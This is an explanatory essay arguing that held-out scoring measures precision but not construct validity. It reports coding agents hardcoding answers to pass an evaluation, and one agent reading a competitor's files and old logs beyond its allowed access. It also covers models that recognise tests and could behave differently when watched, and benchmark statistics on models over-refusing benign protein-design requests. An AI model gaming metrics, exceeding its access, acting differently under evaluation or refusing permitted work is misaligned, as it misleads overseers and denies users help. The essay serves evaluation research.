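# Why held-out scoring cannot detect a metric that measures the wrong thing

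## What a held-out set is for

In machine learning, a held-out set is test material that plays no part in developing a method and is used only to score the finished product. The practice is old and nearly universal. Developers split their data, use one portion to build the product, and use the other to find out how it performs on examples that had no influence on it. Likewise, when AI safety researchers propose a way to make a language model refuse dangerous requests, or to remove some body of knowledge from it, they commonly offer a score on fresh material as evidence that the method works.

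### Four hundred questions

Suppose a team wants a language model to lose its knowledge of a hazardous branch of chemistry. The *method* is the procedure under evaluation, here a round of further training with adjustable settings, such as how long to train and on which texts. The *metric* is the procedure that turns the model's behaviour into a number, here the percentage of four-option multiple-choice questions about that chemistry that the model answers correctly. Lower is better, and a model that guesses will score about 25%. The team writes 400 questions and splits them at random into two sets of 200. The first is the *development set* (often called the validation set), which the team uses to choose the method. It tries 40 settings, scores each resulting model on these questions, and keeps the setting with the lowest score. The second is the *held-out set*, which the team doesn't look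 at until it has made its choice.

Suppose the 40 settings are equally good, and each produces a model that can answer 35% of all such questions. On any particular 200 questions, the scores will scatter around 35%, typically by three or four points. If the scatter is independent from one setting to the next, the lowest of the 40 scores will be near 28%, which looks like a model that has forgotten nearly everything. On the 200 fresh questions, the winner will tend to score about 35%. The seven-point gain is *overfitting*, meaning that it comes from the particular samples in the development set and disappears on fresh ones. Picking the best of many noisy scores is enough to produce it, even in good faith.

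### The fresh score and its margin of error

The development set and the held-out set contain the same kind of question, but the team opens the held-out set only once it can no longer change the model. Let Xᵢ be the result on the i-th held-out question, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, and let μ be the expected score, meaning the probability that this model correctly answers a question from the same source. Each Xᵢ then has expectation μ, and so does the average of all n of them, whether n is 200 or 2. The average is therefore an unbiased estimate of μ, meaning that its errors above and below μ cancel over many draws of fresh questions. A result on a development question need not have expectation μ, because the team picked the model for its results on those questions.

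An unbiased estimate can still be well off in a single draw. Hoeffding's inequality, a result of 1963, limits how often that happens. For n independent scores between 0 and 1 with average X̄,

P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the half-width of a 95% interval, ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). At n = 200 this is about 0.096, so a team that scores 35% on its held-out questions can place μ between roughly 25% and 45%, a range that extends almost down to guessing. At n = 20,000 the half-width is about 0.0096, so a hundred times as many questions make the interval ten times narrower. *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, a 2021 thesis, notes that collecting more held-out data can make the bound arbitrarily tight. But more data only gives a more precise estimate of μ, the metric's expected value. Increasing n does not show whether μ reflects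 the property the team cares about, which is a question of construct validity.

### How reuse wears a held-out set out

The guarantee covers a single use of the held-out set. Suppose the team, disappointed with 35%, adjusts its method, scores the new model on the same 200 held-out questions, and then does so again. If it had fixed all k models in advance, the guarantee would weaken only mildly. The chance that at least one score is off by ε or more would be at most 2k exp(−2nε²), and for 1,000 models and 200 questions the half-width would grow only from 0.096 to about 0.163. But as *Sequential Nature of Recommender Systems Disrupts the Evaluation Process* (2022) explains, the formula no longer holds once earlier scores shape later models. Each new model then depends on the held-out questions, so its errors on them are no longer independent and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. *Model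 Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares how the error grows in the two cases. For k models that do not depend on the test data, it is of the order √(log k / n), whereas a simple adaptive strategy can push it to √(k/n), which makes the guarantee worthless by the time k approaches n. One such strategy is to submit many sheets of random answers, keep those that happen to score above chance, and combine them by majority vote, which will fit the hidden answers without any knowledge of the subject.

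A held-out set stays reliable for longer if the tester reveals less about the results. In the Ladder scheme, the tester reports a score only when a new model beats the best one so far. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, went further and returned a single bit, "improved" or "not improved". With 5,000 test examples, at most 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, their 95% margin is about 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh, however the developer uses the bits. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (2026) applies a related idea to agents that modify themselves, spreading an error budget over every possible history of accept-or-reject decisions.

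### The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

Theory gave good reason to distrust the most heavily used test sets in the field. Researchers had compared image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade, and they routinely tuned their models against the test images. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, and ImageNet is far larger, with 1,000 classes. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) gathered about 2,000 new images from the same source as CIFAR-10, using the original selection procedure and search keywords, and ran 30 existing classifiers on them. On a set of that size, the confidence interval for a measured accuracy of 90% is 88.6% to 91.3%. The accuracy of widely used networks fell from about 93% to about 85%.

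A year later Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, added 10,000 new ImageNet images and found that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They concluded that overfitting through reuse of the test sets was not the cause, although it would also produce falls like these. If years of tuning had fitted models to the old images, the latest models should have lost the most, because they had the most tuning behind them, but they tended to lose the least. The ranking of models hardly changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old test set went with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set.

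That left small differences in the data as the leading explanation, and for ImageNet the researchers showed how much these matter. They assembled three new test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how much agreement they required among crowd workers that a picture belonged to its class. Average accuracy on the three sets differed from that on the original by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points. The researchers acknowledged that reuse might also have lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, which their comparison would not reveal. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later showed that noise in the workers' votes had let harder pictures into the new ImageNet set than its builders intended. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained, and so less that reuse could account for.

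The finding also extends beyond photographs. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the public rankings of over a hundred Kaggle competitions, which entrants could check after each submission, with final rankings on data used once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Part of the reason may be that real models are much less independent than the 40 settings in the example above, so there are fewer chances for one to score well by luck. Among 66 ImageNet classifiers, Mania and colleagues found that two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been unrelated.

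### Research agents and the score they climb

A research agent can now do much of this tuning without a person. It is an AI system that proposes methods, runs experiments and uses the scores to decide what to try next. It typically starts with training data, a scoring script that it may run but not alter, and a file of code that it may edit. The agent changes the code, trains or modifies a model, runs the script, and records the score. It keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise restores the previous version. It repeats this process until time runs out or progress stops. This pattern is called "autoresearch", after an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

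The loop is not specific to any subject. In safety research, the editable file might hold an algorithm for removing knowledge from a model, a recipe for training it to refuse, or a detector of deceptive answers, and the script would score each attempt on a development set of questions, attacks or models. The researchers withhold more material, of the same or another kind, from the agent and score the final method on it. An agent can make hundreds of passes through the loop in a run, and each pass reuses the development set, so the development score alone is not very reliable.

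How badly agents overfit depends a good deal on what they can access. On eight ordinary machine-learning tasks, from census tables to language modelling, Bertran and colleagues let agents see only the development score, and development and held-out results moved together for up to several hundred iterations. When they gave agents the development examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 recorded models did more than 10% better on the development set than on the held-out one. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on the design of such agents, reports that on a suite of Kaggle-style competitions, choosing the final entry by its test score instead of its development score would have raised the rate of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. It attributes this both to agents gaming self-reported scores and to the use of one set for both search and final selection. Agents could hardly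 game the scores in the score-only experiments, where scoring ran outside their workspace, and this may partly explain why those experiments showed less overfitting.

Gaps are larger when researchers deliberately plant shortcuts. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted them in tables of synthetic data. For instance, they let records from the same user or device appear in both the training and the public test data, so that an agent could look up an answer instead of predicting it. AI judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven agents as exploiting a shortcut. The gains collapsed on the hidden split, which did not contain the shortcuts.

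### The Quran recitation study

*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, July 2026) shows the whole sequence on a working product. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, wrote part of an application that checks recitation of the Quran from memory. The program takes an error-prone automatic transcript and must identify the verses, divide the transcript among them, and reject recordings that contain no recitation. The metric is the sum of the error rates on these three tasks, and an empty program scores 2.0. Each agent had three runs, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour.

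In the first round, the metric could be exploited because the script scored the program on the same 258 recordings that the agent was working with and printed the correct verse numbers in its failure reports. Codex reached a mean score of 0.0071, apparently ten times better than Claude Code's 0.0783. But at the thirteenth experiment, about where the Claude runs stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead. It gained the rest of its lead largely by writing answers to individual recordings into its code. Its programs contained 19 to 41 such verse numbers per run, including one entry that matched a single garbled transcript to its verse, while the Claude programs contained none.

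For the second round, the researchers gave the agents 151 recordings and held out 107. They removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told both agents that a held-out set existed, and isolated each run from the others. The researchers themselves then scored the final programs on the held-out recordings.

| Run | Development score | Held-out score | Held-out score without the rejection term |
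|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 1 | 0.0441 | 0.0796 | 0.0796 |
| Claude Code 2 | 0.0982 | 0.1534 | 0.1534 |
| Claude Code 3 | 0.0661 | 0.1306 | 0.1306 |
| Codex 1 | 0.0075 | 0.0869 | 0.0869 |
| Codex 2 | 0.0451 | 0.5882 | 0.0882 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0082 | 0.0793 | 0.0793 |

Codex's programs no longer contained memorised verse numbers, and Codex lost its tenfold lead. Two of its runs still pushed the development score below 0.01, but they scored about ten times worse on fresh recordings, so most of the final improvement did not carry over. The held-out scores also showed that Codex's programs identified and divided verses better than Claude Code's, with a mean error of 0.085 against 0.121, although the researchers, having seen the memorised answers, had expected them to transfer badly. Codex's one poor total came from a single recording that it should have rejected. The held-out set contained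 only two such recordings, so one mistake added 0.5 to the total.

These numbers come from three runs per agent on one task, so they are weak evidence about the agents in general. The researchers also made four changes at once, so they cannot tell which of them ended the memorising. An instruction was not enough to keep the agents away from the material. During early attempts at the second round, one Codex run used a shared version-control database to read old logs and a competitor's unfinished program, and one Claude run started in a folder where the test file was visible. The researchers discarded both runs and started again with copies that contained no held-out data.

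The metric stayed the same throughout. It uses only transcripts, so, as Askarbekuly and colleagues note, it cannot assess pronunciation. Anyone who used it to measure how well the application checks a recitation as a whole would leave out pronunciation, whether they scored 107 fresh recordings or 107,000.

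## What it means for a metric to measure the wrong thing

The *construct* is the property researchers want to know about. In the Quran study, it is how well the program checks a recitation, including the pronunciation that the metric left out. In AI safety, it might be whether a model is honest, or whether it still has some dangerous knowledge. Researchers need a metric because they can't observe such properties directly. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the metric's scores reflect the construct. Metric error is the difference between the expected score and the construct's true value.

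Reliability and generalization are easy to mistake for validity. A metric is reliable if repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and its scores generalize if they carry over to new cases. Suppose the team from the chemistry example has trained its model to pick an option at random on four-option chemistry questions, but the model will still explain a synthesis to anyone who asks in ordinary prose. The model scores 25% on Monday, 26% on Tuesday, and 25% on 200 new questions written by the team. The metric is reliable and the score generalizes, yet the model has lost none of its chemistry knowledge. Researchers call this suppression, as opposed to removal. The fault lies in the question format, which the new questions share.

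Reliability does matter for validity, because noise limits how closely a metric can follow anything. If X and X′ are two runs of the same metric with independent random errors, and C is the construct, classical test theory gives

|corr(X, C)| ≤ √corr(X, X′).

If two runs of a metric correlate at 0.81, the metric's correlation with the construct can be at most 0.9. This is only an upper limit, since two runs may agree perfectly and still have no correlation with the construct.

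### The Volkswagen emissions test

American regulators certify a car by measuring its exhaust while it follows a set pattern of speeds on rollers, called a chassis dynamometer. They use the result as a proxy for how much the car will pollute in use. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software could recognise the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, the software tracked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the test procedure, the car ran its full emission controls. Otherwise it switched to a "road calibration" and emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

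A regulator who doubted the result could have tested another car from the same production line, or five hundred more. They all had the same software, so each would have passed with a similar reading. Although the first car was typical of the others, the test drive did not represent ordinary driving.

The difference came to light when researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of three diesel cars on the road, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. They connected a portable analyser to each exhaust pipe and drove through cities, along motorways and over hills in California. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, reported that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 and a Passat by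 a factor of 5 to 20. Both cars had met the limit on the rollers. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes, so the equipment or the routes were unlikely to have caused the high readings.

These results did not yet prove deceit, and Volkswagen offered technical explanations and a recall. In 2015 emissions were still too high when California's regulator tested cars with the updated software on the road and on rollers with a changed driving pattern. Volkswagen admitted the deception that September, when regulators would not certify its next diesel models without an explanation. Throughout, the investigators kept the cars and the pollutant the same and changed how they measured.

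Language models may be able to recognise tests too. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. That ability alone does not show that a model behaves differently when tested, whereas Volkswagen's software both recognised the test and changed the car's behaviour.

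### A construct with no yardstick

Road emissions can be measured directly to check the laboratory result. Psychologists developed the theory of construct validity for properties that can't be measured directly, such as anxiety and intelligence, which they call constructs. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect it with other constructs and with observable behaviour. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them. If a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have tested the prediction poorly.

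A deception detector might compute a score from a language model's internal activity. If the score measures deception, it should rise when the model has a reason to say something false and does so despite having the information to get it right. It should stay low when the model is merely mistaken. If it rises just as much for mistakes, the detector may be responding to falsehood in general, deception may have no common internal signature, or the statements labeled as lies in the experiment may also have been mistakes. Testing the detector on more statements of the kind used to build it would not help researchers decide among these explanations.

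### One trait, several methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) put reliability and validity on a single scale. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, using methods as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. Scoring on held-out questions of the same kind belongs at the reliability end.

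They measure several traits, each by several methods, and tabulate all the correlations. Different measures of one trait should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits, even ones that share a method (discriminant validity). If an anxiety questionnaire correlates more strongly with an honesty questionnaire than with an observer's ratings of anxiety, much of the score comes from how people fill in questionnaires.

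In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this procedure to language models. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and kept 48 after screening. Safety benchmarks that share a label, such as "bias" or "refusal", often ranked the models differently, with some correlations near or below zero. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like refusal benchmarks with free answers. Across pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

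Weak agreement does not show which benchmark is flawed, or even that any is. As Desai and colleagues point out, "bias" may cover several distinct properties that need not vary together. Their analysis also does not remove the effect of general ability, which raises scores on many benchmarks. Still, the approach can provide evidence for a benchmark as well as against it. OR-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, correlated far more strongly with other tests of over-refusal than with any of the capability benchmarks they compared it with.

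### Too little, or something irrelevant

Samuel Messick's 1995 paper *Validity of Psychological Assessment* identifies two main ways a test can go wrong. It can cover too little of what it is meant to measure (construct underrepresentation), or its scores can vary with something else (construct-irrelevant variance). For example, a refusal rate based on single messages covers too little if attackers spread a dangerous request over ten harmless-looking messages.

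BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, illustrates the other fault. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must identify who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it associates strength with men, or simply because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer could therefore improve a model's bias score by making it reason better. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new commercial model.

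### Validity as causation

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, the networks and correlation tables don't make a test valid, though correlations can be evidence that it is.

The definition fits unlearning well. Among ordinary models, those that know more chemistry answer more chemistry questions correctly, and the correlation may be very high. But in the model that picks at random, training has stopped knowledge from affecting the score, which is 25% whether or not the chemistry is still in the weights. The definition also suggests checking a metric directly, by changing the attribute on purpose and seeing whether the score changes. The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to meet in AI safety than it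 sounds, because it is far from obvious that "harmlessness" is one property of a model rather than a name for many separate habits.

Much of the testing profession instead attaches validity to the claims people draw from a score, and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) does the same. On this view, one score may support a narrow claim but not a broad one. The dispute makes little difference to held-out scoring, because more questions of the same kind neither establish a causal link nor justify a broader claim.

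### Two reviews of benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how often people who build benchmarks deal with these problems. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, a language model narrowed these to 522, and human reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered a fixed list of questions about each paper. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the percentages are best read as approximate.

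Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. Elsewhere the review applies the 47.8% to all 445 benchmarks, but if the figure applies only to papers with definitions, about 41% of the benchmarks rest on a widely accepted definition. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. The review covers only conference papers, so it leaves out many benchmarks that AI companies build for themselves.

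Bean and colleagues recommend keeping a held-out set to guard against contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data. They list defining the phenomenon and justifying the metric as separate tasks. One of their examples is the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Success on AIME problems does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers, and a secret set of new AIME problems would not test this either, because its numbers would also be chosen for easy arithmetic.

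*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170, or 81%, test only for risks that their designers specified in advance, for instance with a fixed list of jailbreak prompts. This is underrepresentation in Messick's sense. The main or only result of 166 benchmarks is a pass-or-fail rate, and just 36 distinguish degrees of harm. Under a pass-or-fail rate, a model that gives one usable weapon recipe in a hundred answers can get the same score as a model that gives one mild insult in a hundred. Yu and colleagues also combined failure rates with estimates of how common dangerous requests are in practice, and calculated that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in the risk they pose in use.

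### Code that passes its tests

In software, researchers have measured the gap between a metric and what people want from it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch for each problem, and hidden tests check whether it works. In practice, a patch enters a project only if a maintainer, someone responsible for the code, agrees to merge it. Many people still read the percentage of patches that pass the tests as the share of real problems that the model can solve.

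*Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (METR, 2026) compared passing the tests with being accepted by maintainers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects and gave them 296 patches by five models, without saying whether a human or an AI had written them. The maintainers also judged 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They accepted 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing. After this correction, the models' acceptance rates were still an average of 24 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7), and about half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

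Some rejected patches were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the reported problem, so the tests had missed even functional faults. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise after comments, and METR does not take the result as a limit on what the models could do. Tests can also reject correct solutions, which OpenAI notes can happen when programmers wrote the tests for one particular change. METR found this for one of 27 problems in a small check.

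The newest of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and the tests now do little to separate leading models. Vals AI, which runs public comparisons of models, lists Claude Opus 5 at 90% or more for every length of task. The best model scored 45.5% in October 2026 on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which grades patches by criteria that maintainers wrote. FrontierCode uses different tasks, so the difference between these two figures is not the gap METR measured. Cognition also sells a coding agent.

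A maintainer's verdict is also an imperfect metric, as the 68% acceptance rate for already merged patches suggests. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), projects had merged 73.5% of the AI-written changes studied, including many that introduced new warnings from an automatic code checker. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards. METR's comparison therefore shows that maintainers judge patches by a different standard from the hidden tests, but not that the maintainers' standard gives the true value of the construct.

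### "The construct is whatever the metric measures"

An operationalist would reject the distinction between construct and metric. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept means nothing more than the operations we use to measure it, and the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. On this view, "hazardous chemistry knowledge" is the score on the questions, so the metric cannot measure the wrong thing. The position has some appeal where definitions are contested, because if researchers cannot agree on what harmlessness is, it is hard to say what a harmlessness score leaves out.

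If a metric defines what it measures, as operationalists hold, two metrics can never disagree about the same thing. If a model fails the multiple-choice test but explains the synthesis in conversation, the operationalist has to say that it lacks one kind of knowledge and has another, and that neither result bears on the other. Bridgman accepted this sort of consequence, holding that length measured with rods and length measured with light are strictly different concepts. But the same reasoning would make the Volkswagens clean cars, since they met the emissions limit on the test rollers. American law already banned software that defeats emission controls outside the test, because the purpose of the limit was cleaner air.

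The operationalist can make a narrower claim. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish a construct from a criterion, which is directly observable, such as accuracy on linear algebra questions from a particular textbook. "This model answers 25% of such questions correctly" is a claim about a criterion, and a held-out set is the right evidence for it. A developer who makes only that claim avoids the problem of construct validity, but can't also claim that the knowledge is gone.

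### "A metric that predicts well is good enough"

On a pragmatic view, it doesn't matter what a metric measures as long as it predicts what people care about. This view has some support. Salaudeen and colleagues observe that when changes in training raise scores on several benchmarks, they tend to improve performance on new, practical tasks as well, and METR does not advise against using benchmarks to compare models.

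A held-out score predicts only more scores on the same metric, so checking whether the metric predicts the outcome requires measuring the outcome itself. A model that ranks well on the metric may still fall short on the outcome. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that top its index of capabilities.

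Two metrics can even rank the same models differently. METR converted its results into time horizons, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's horizon was 39 minutes when scored by the hidden tests, second among the five models, but only two minutes when scored by the maintainers' verdicts, level with the oldest model in the comparison. These estimates are rough because few of the tasks are long, but METR also found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

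In AI safety, the outcome a metric is meant to predict is often too rare or too well hidden to check the metric against it. For example, nobody knows how many poisonings a chatbot's refusals have prevented. Yu and colleagues object that benchmark designers still treat refusal rates as a measure of real-world harm, and warn that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm. A metric that has predicted the outcome so far can also stop predicting it once someone works to improve the score. The roller test predicted the BMW's emissions on most roads fairly well, but not those of the Volkswagens, whose makers had written software to pass it.

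## The argument, premise by premise

When a team publishes a development score, readers take it as an estimate of how the model really stands on new material. Let S_dev be that score. Let μ_dev and μ_new be the metric's expected scores on material of the development kind and on new material, and let V_new be the true value of the construct on the new material, on the same scale as the metric. Then

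S_dev − V_new = (S_dev − μ_dev) + (μ_dev − μ_new) + (μ_new − V_new).

The equation holds for any numbers, because μ_dev and μ_new each cancel. The first bracket is sampling luck, including any gain from keeping the best of many attempts. The second is the effect of the change of material, and the third is metric error.

In the chemistry example, the best of the 40 settings scored 28% on the development questions, but its expected score was 35% on both those questions and fresh ones. Suppose the model would answer 80% correctly if it used everything still in its weights. The development score is then 52 points too low. Of those points, 7 come from luck, none from the change of material, and 45 from metric error.

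A held-out set supplies a second score, S_held, and the team compares the two:

S_dev − S_held = (S_dev − μ_dev) + (μ_dev − μ_new) − (S_held − μ_new).

The last bracket is fresh noise from the held-out sample. This noise shrinks as the sample grows. Neither V nor metric error appears in the equation. If the held-out score is 35%, the team finds and corrects the 7 points due to luck, but the other 45 points remain.

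Recht and colleagues used a split of this kind to analyse their rebuilt ImageNet test set. They divided the fall in accuracy into an "adaptivity gap" (overfitting from tuning on the old images), a "distribution gap" (the change in the kind of images) and a "generalization gap" (random sampling error in the new test set). Each term is a difference between two error rates, so the split leaves out metric error. They didn't need to include it because they were asking whether accuracy carries over. They also note that it is unclear how to separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap for a single model, so they tested many.

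### When a flaw shows in the gap

Write the metric's expected score as μ = V + b, where b is the metric error. The change-of-material term becomes

μ_dev − μ_new = (V_dev − V_new) + (b_dev − b_new).

If the team divides one pool of questions at random, both differences are zero. The error cancels whatever its size, so a perfect metric and one that is wrong by 45 points produce the same expected gap. A flaw can affect the gap only if its size differs between the two sets. Even then, an opposite change in V can cancel the difference, or noise can hide it. With two sets of 200 questions and a true score near 35%, chance will often produce a gap of several points, and about one time in twenty a gap of more than nine.

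Even a large gap is ambiguous, because a change in either b or V could produce the same gap. Suppose the chemistry team holds out questions that require prose answers, and the model gets 80% of them right. The multiple-choice format may have concealed knowledge that the model had all along, in which case b changed. Or the prose questions may cover reactions that the training didn't cover, so that the method worked on one part of the subject but failed to generalize to another, in which case V changed.

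The ambiguity narrows when the construct is a single fact about the whole model, such as whether a certain document is recoverable from its weights. V is then the same for both sets, so a real difference in expected scores must come from b. The team would know that the metric is wrong on at least one set, but not which set's score is more accurate.

The fall in accuracy on the new ImageNet pictures shows how hard a gap can be to interpret. Engstrom and colleagues traced most of it to noise in the votes that the builders had used to match new pictures to old ones. In their analogy, someone has a pile of two-headed coins and a large pile of fair ones, flips every coin ten times, and keeps the few fair coins that land heads each time. The two groups now have identical records, but on the next ten flips the fair coins will land heads only about half the time. When the researchers had 40 workers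 look at each picture, average agreement with the label was 85.2% for the old ImageNet pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. They could not have found that difference from the accuracy figures alone.

### A model that refuses everything

Suppose a model refuses every request with the same sentence, and its developer scores it by the percentage of harmful prompts it refuses. The developer wants to know whether the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. A simple way to measure this on the same scale is to average the two success rates. The model refuses 100% of harmful prompts and answers 0% of harmless ones, so V is 50%, the same as for a model that refuses at random. The metric gives 100%, so b is 50 points.

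The developer now tests the model on held-out prompts and gets 100%. The model ignores its input, so it has not overfit, and it also scores 100% on new prompts about other dangers, in other languages or with cleverer disguises. All of these sets contain only harmful prompts, so b is 50 points on each and the gap is always zero.

A larger sample makes the result look more secure. If the model refuses 200 prompts out of 200, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the expected refusal rate is at least 98.5%. With 20,000 out of 20,000, the lower limit rises to 99.985%. Both limits on the refusal rate are correct, but the true value of the construct is still 50%.

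Survey researchers call a related effect the big data paradox. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys that estimated how many adults in India had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine between May and September 2021. One had a median sample of 25,000 and the other 2,700. Simple random samples of those sizes would have margins of error of about 0.6 and 1.9 percentage points. Compared with the official vaccination records, the larger survey was off by 37 points on average and the smaller by 14. The larger survey did not draw its respondents at random, so its error came more from who answered than from what they were asked. Collecting more answers the same way would not have removed that error, and measuring it required the official records.

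Some deployed models come close to the refuse-everything case. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requests for help with protein design. A control set contained 15 openly harmful prompts, each given to every model five times, and seven models refused all 75 times. The main test used matched prompts that differed only in the target protein, which was either an ordinary human protein (benign) or one from a dangerous pathogen or toxin (dual-use). The last column below is Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. It is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0 for none.

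| Model | Refused, harmful control prompts | Refused, benign prompts | Refused, dual-use prompts | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 100% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 32.3% | 100% | 0.677 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 |
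| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |

The seven models are tied on the control prompts, and adding more prompts of that kind would probably leave them nearly tied. Refusals of benign requests more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but a developer who tracked only the harmful prompts would have recorded no change.

The comparison covers only one scientific field and one month, May 2026. On the control prompts, Anthropic's refusals came from a filter around the model, so they reflect the behavior of the service and not necessarily that of the model. Youden's J is also flawed because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, although those prompts describe legitimate research. But the pattern also appears outside biology. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.836 between models' safety scores and their tendency to refuse harmless questions. Models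 in the Qwen 3.5 family scored 98–99% on safety but answered only 78–84% of the harmless prompts.

### Two models that no scoring can separate

The arithmetic so far concerns one metric at a time, but a more general argument applies to a whole class of tests. Suppose that models A and B give the same outputs, with the same probabilities, on every prompt that a test could draw. A score depends on the prompts, the outputs and any randomness in the grading. These have the same distribution for A and B, so the scores do too, whatever the scoring rule and however many prompts the tester uses. If A has the property in question and B lacks it, any verdict that the test supports equally for both is wrong about one of them.

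Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this as a theorem about models that can pick up cues that they are being tested. The theorem assumes that the tester observes a finite set of interactions, that a model's behaviour may depend on the cues, and that two models exist that behave identically throughout the test and differently outside it. Under these assumptions, the tester cannot use any test of that kind to identify which of the two models they have. Santos-Grueiro notes that more data from the same testing regime does not help.

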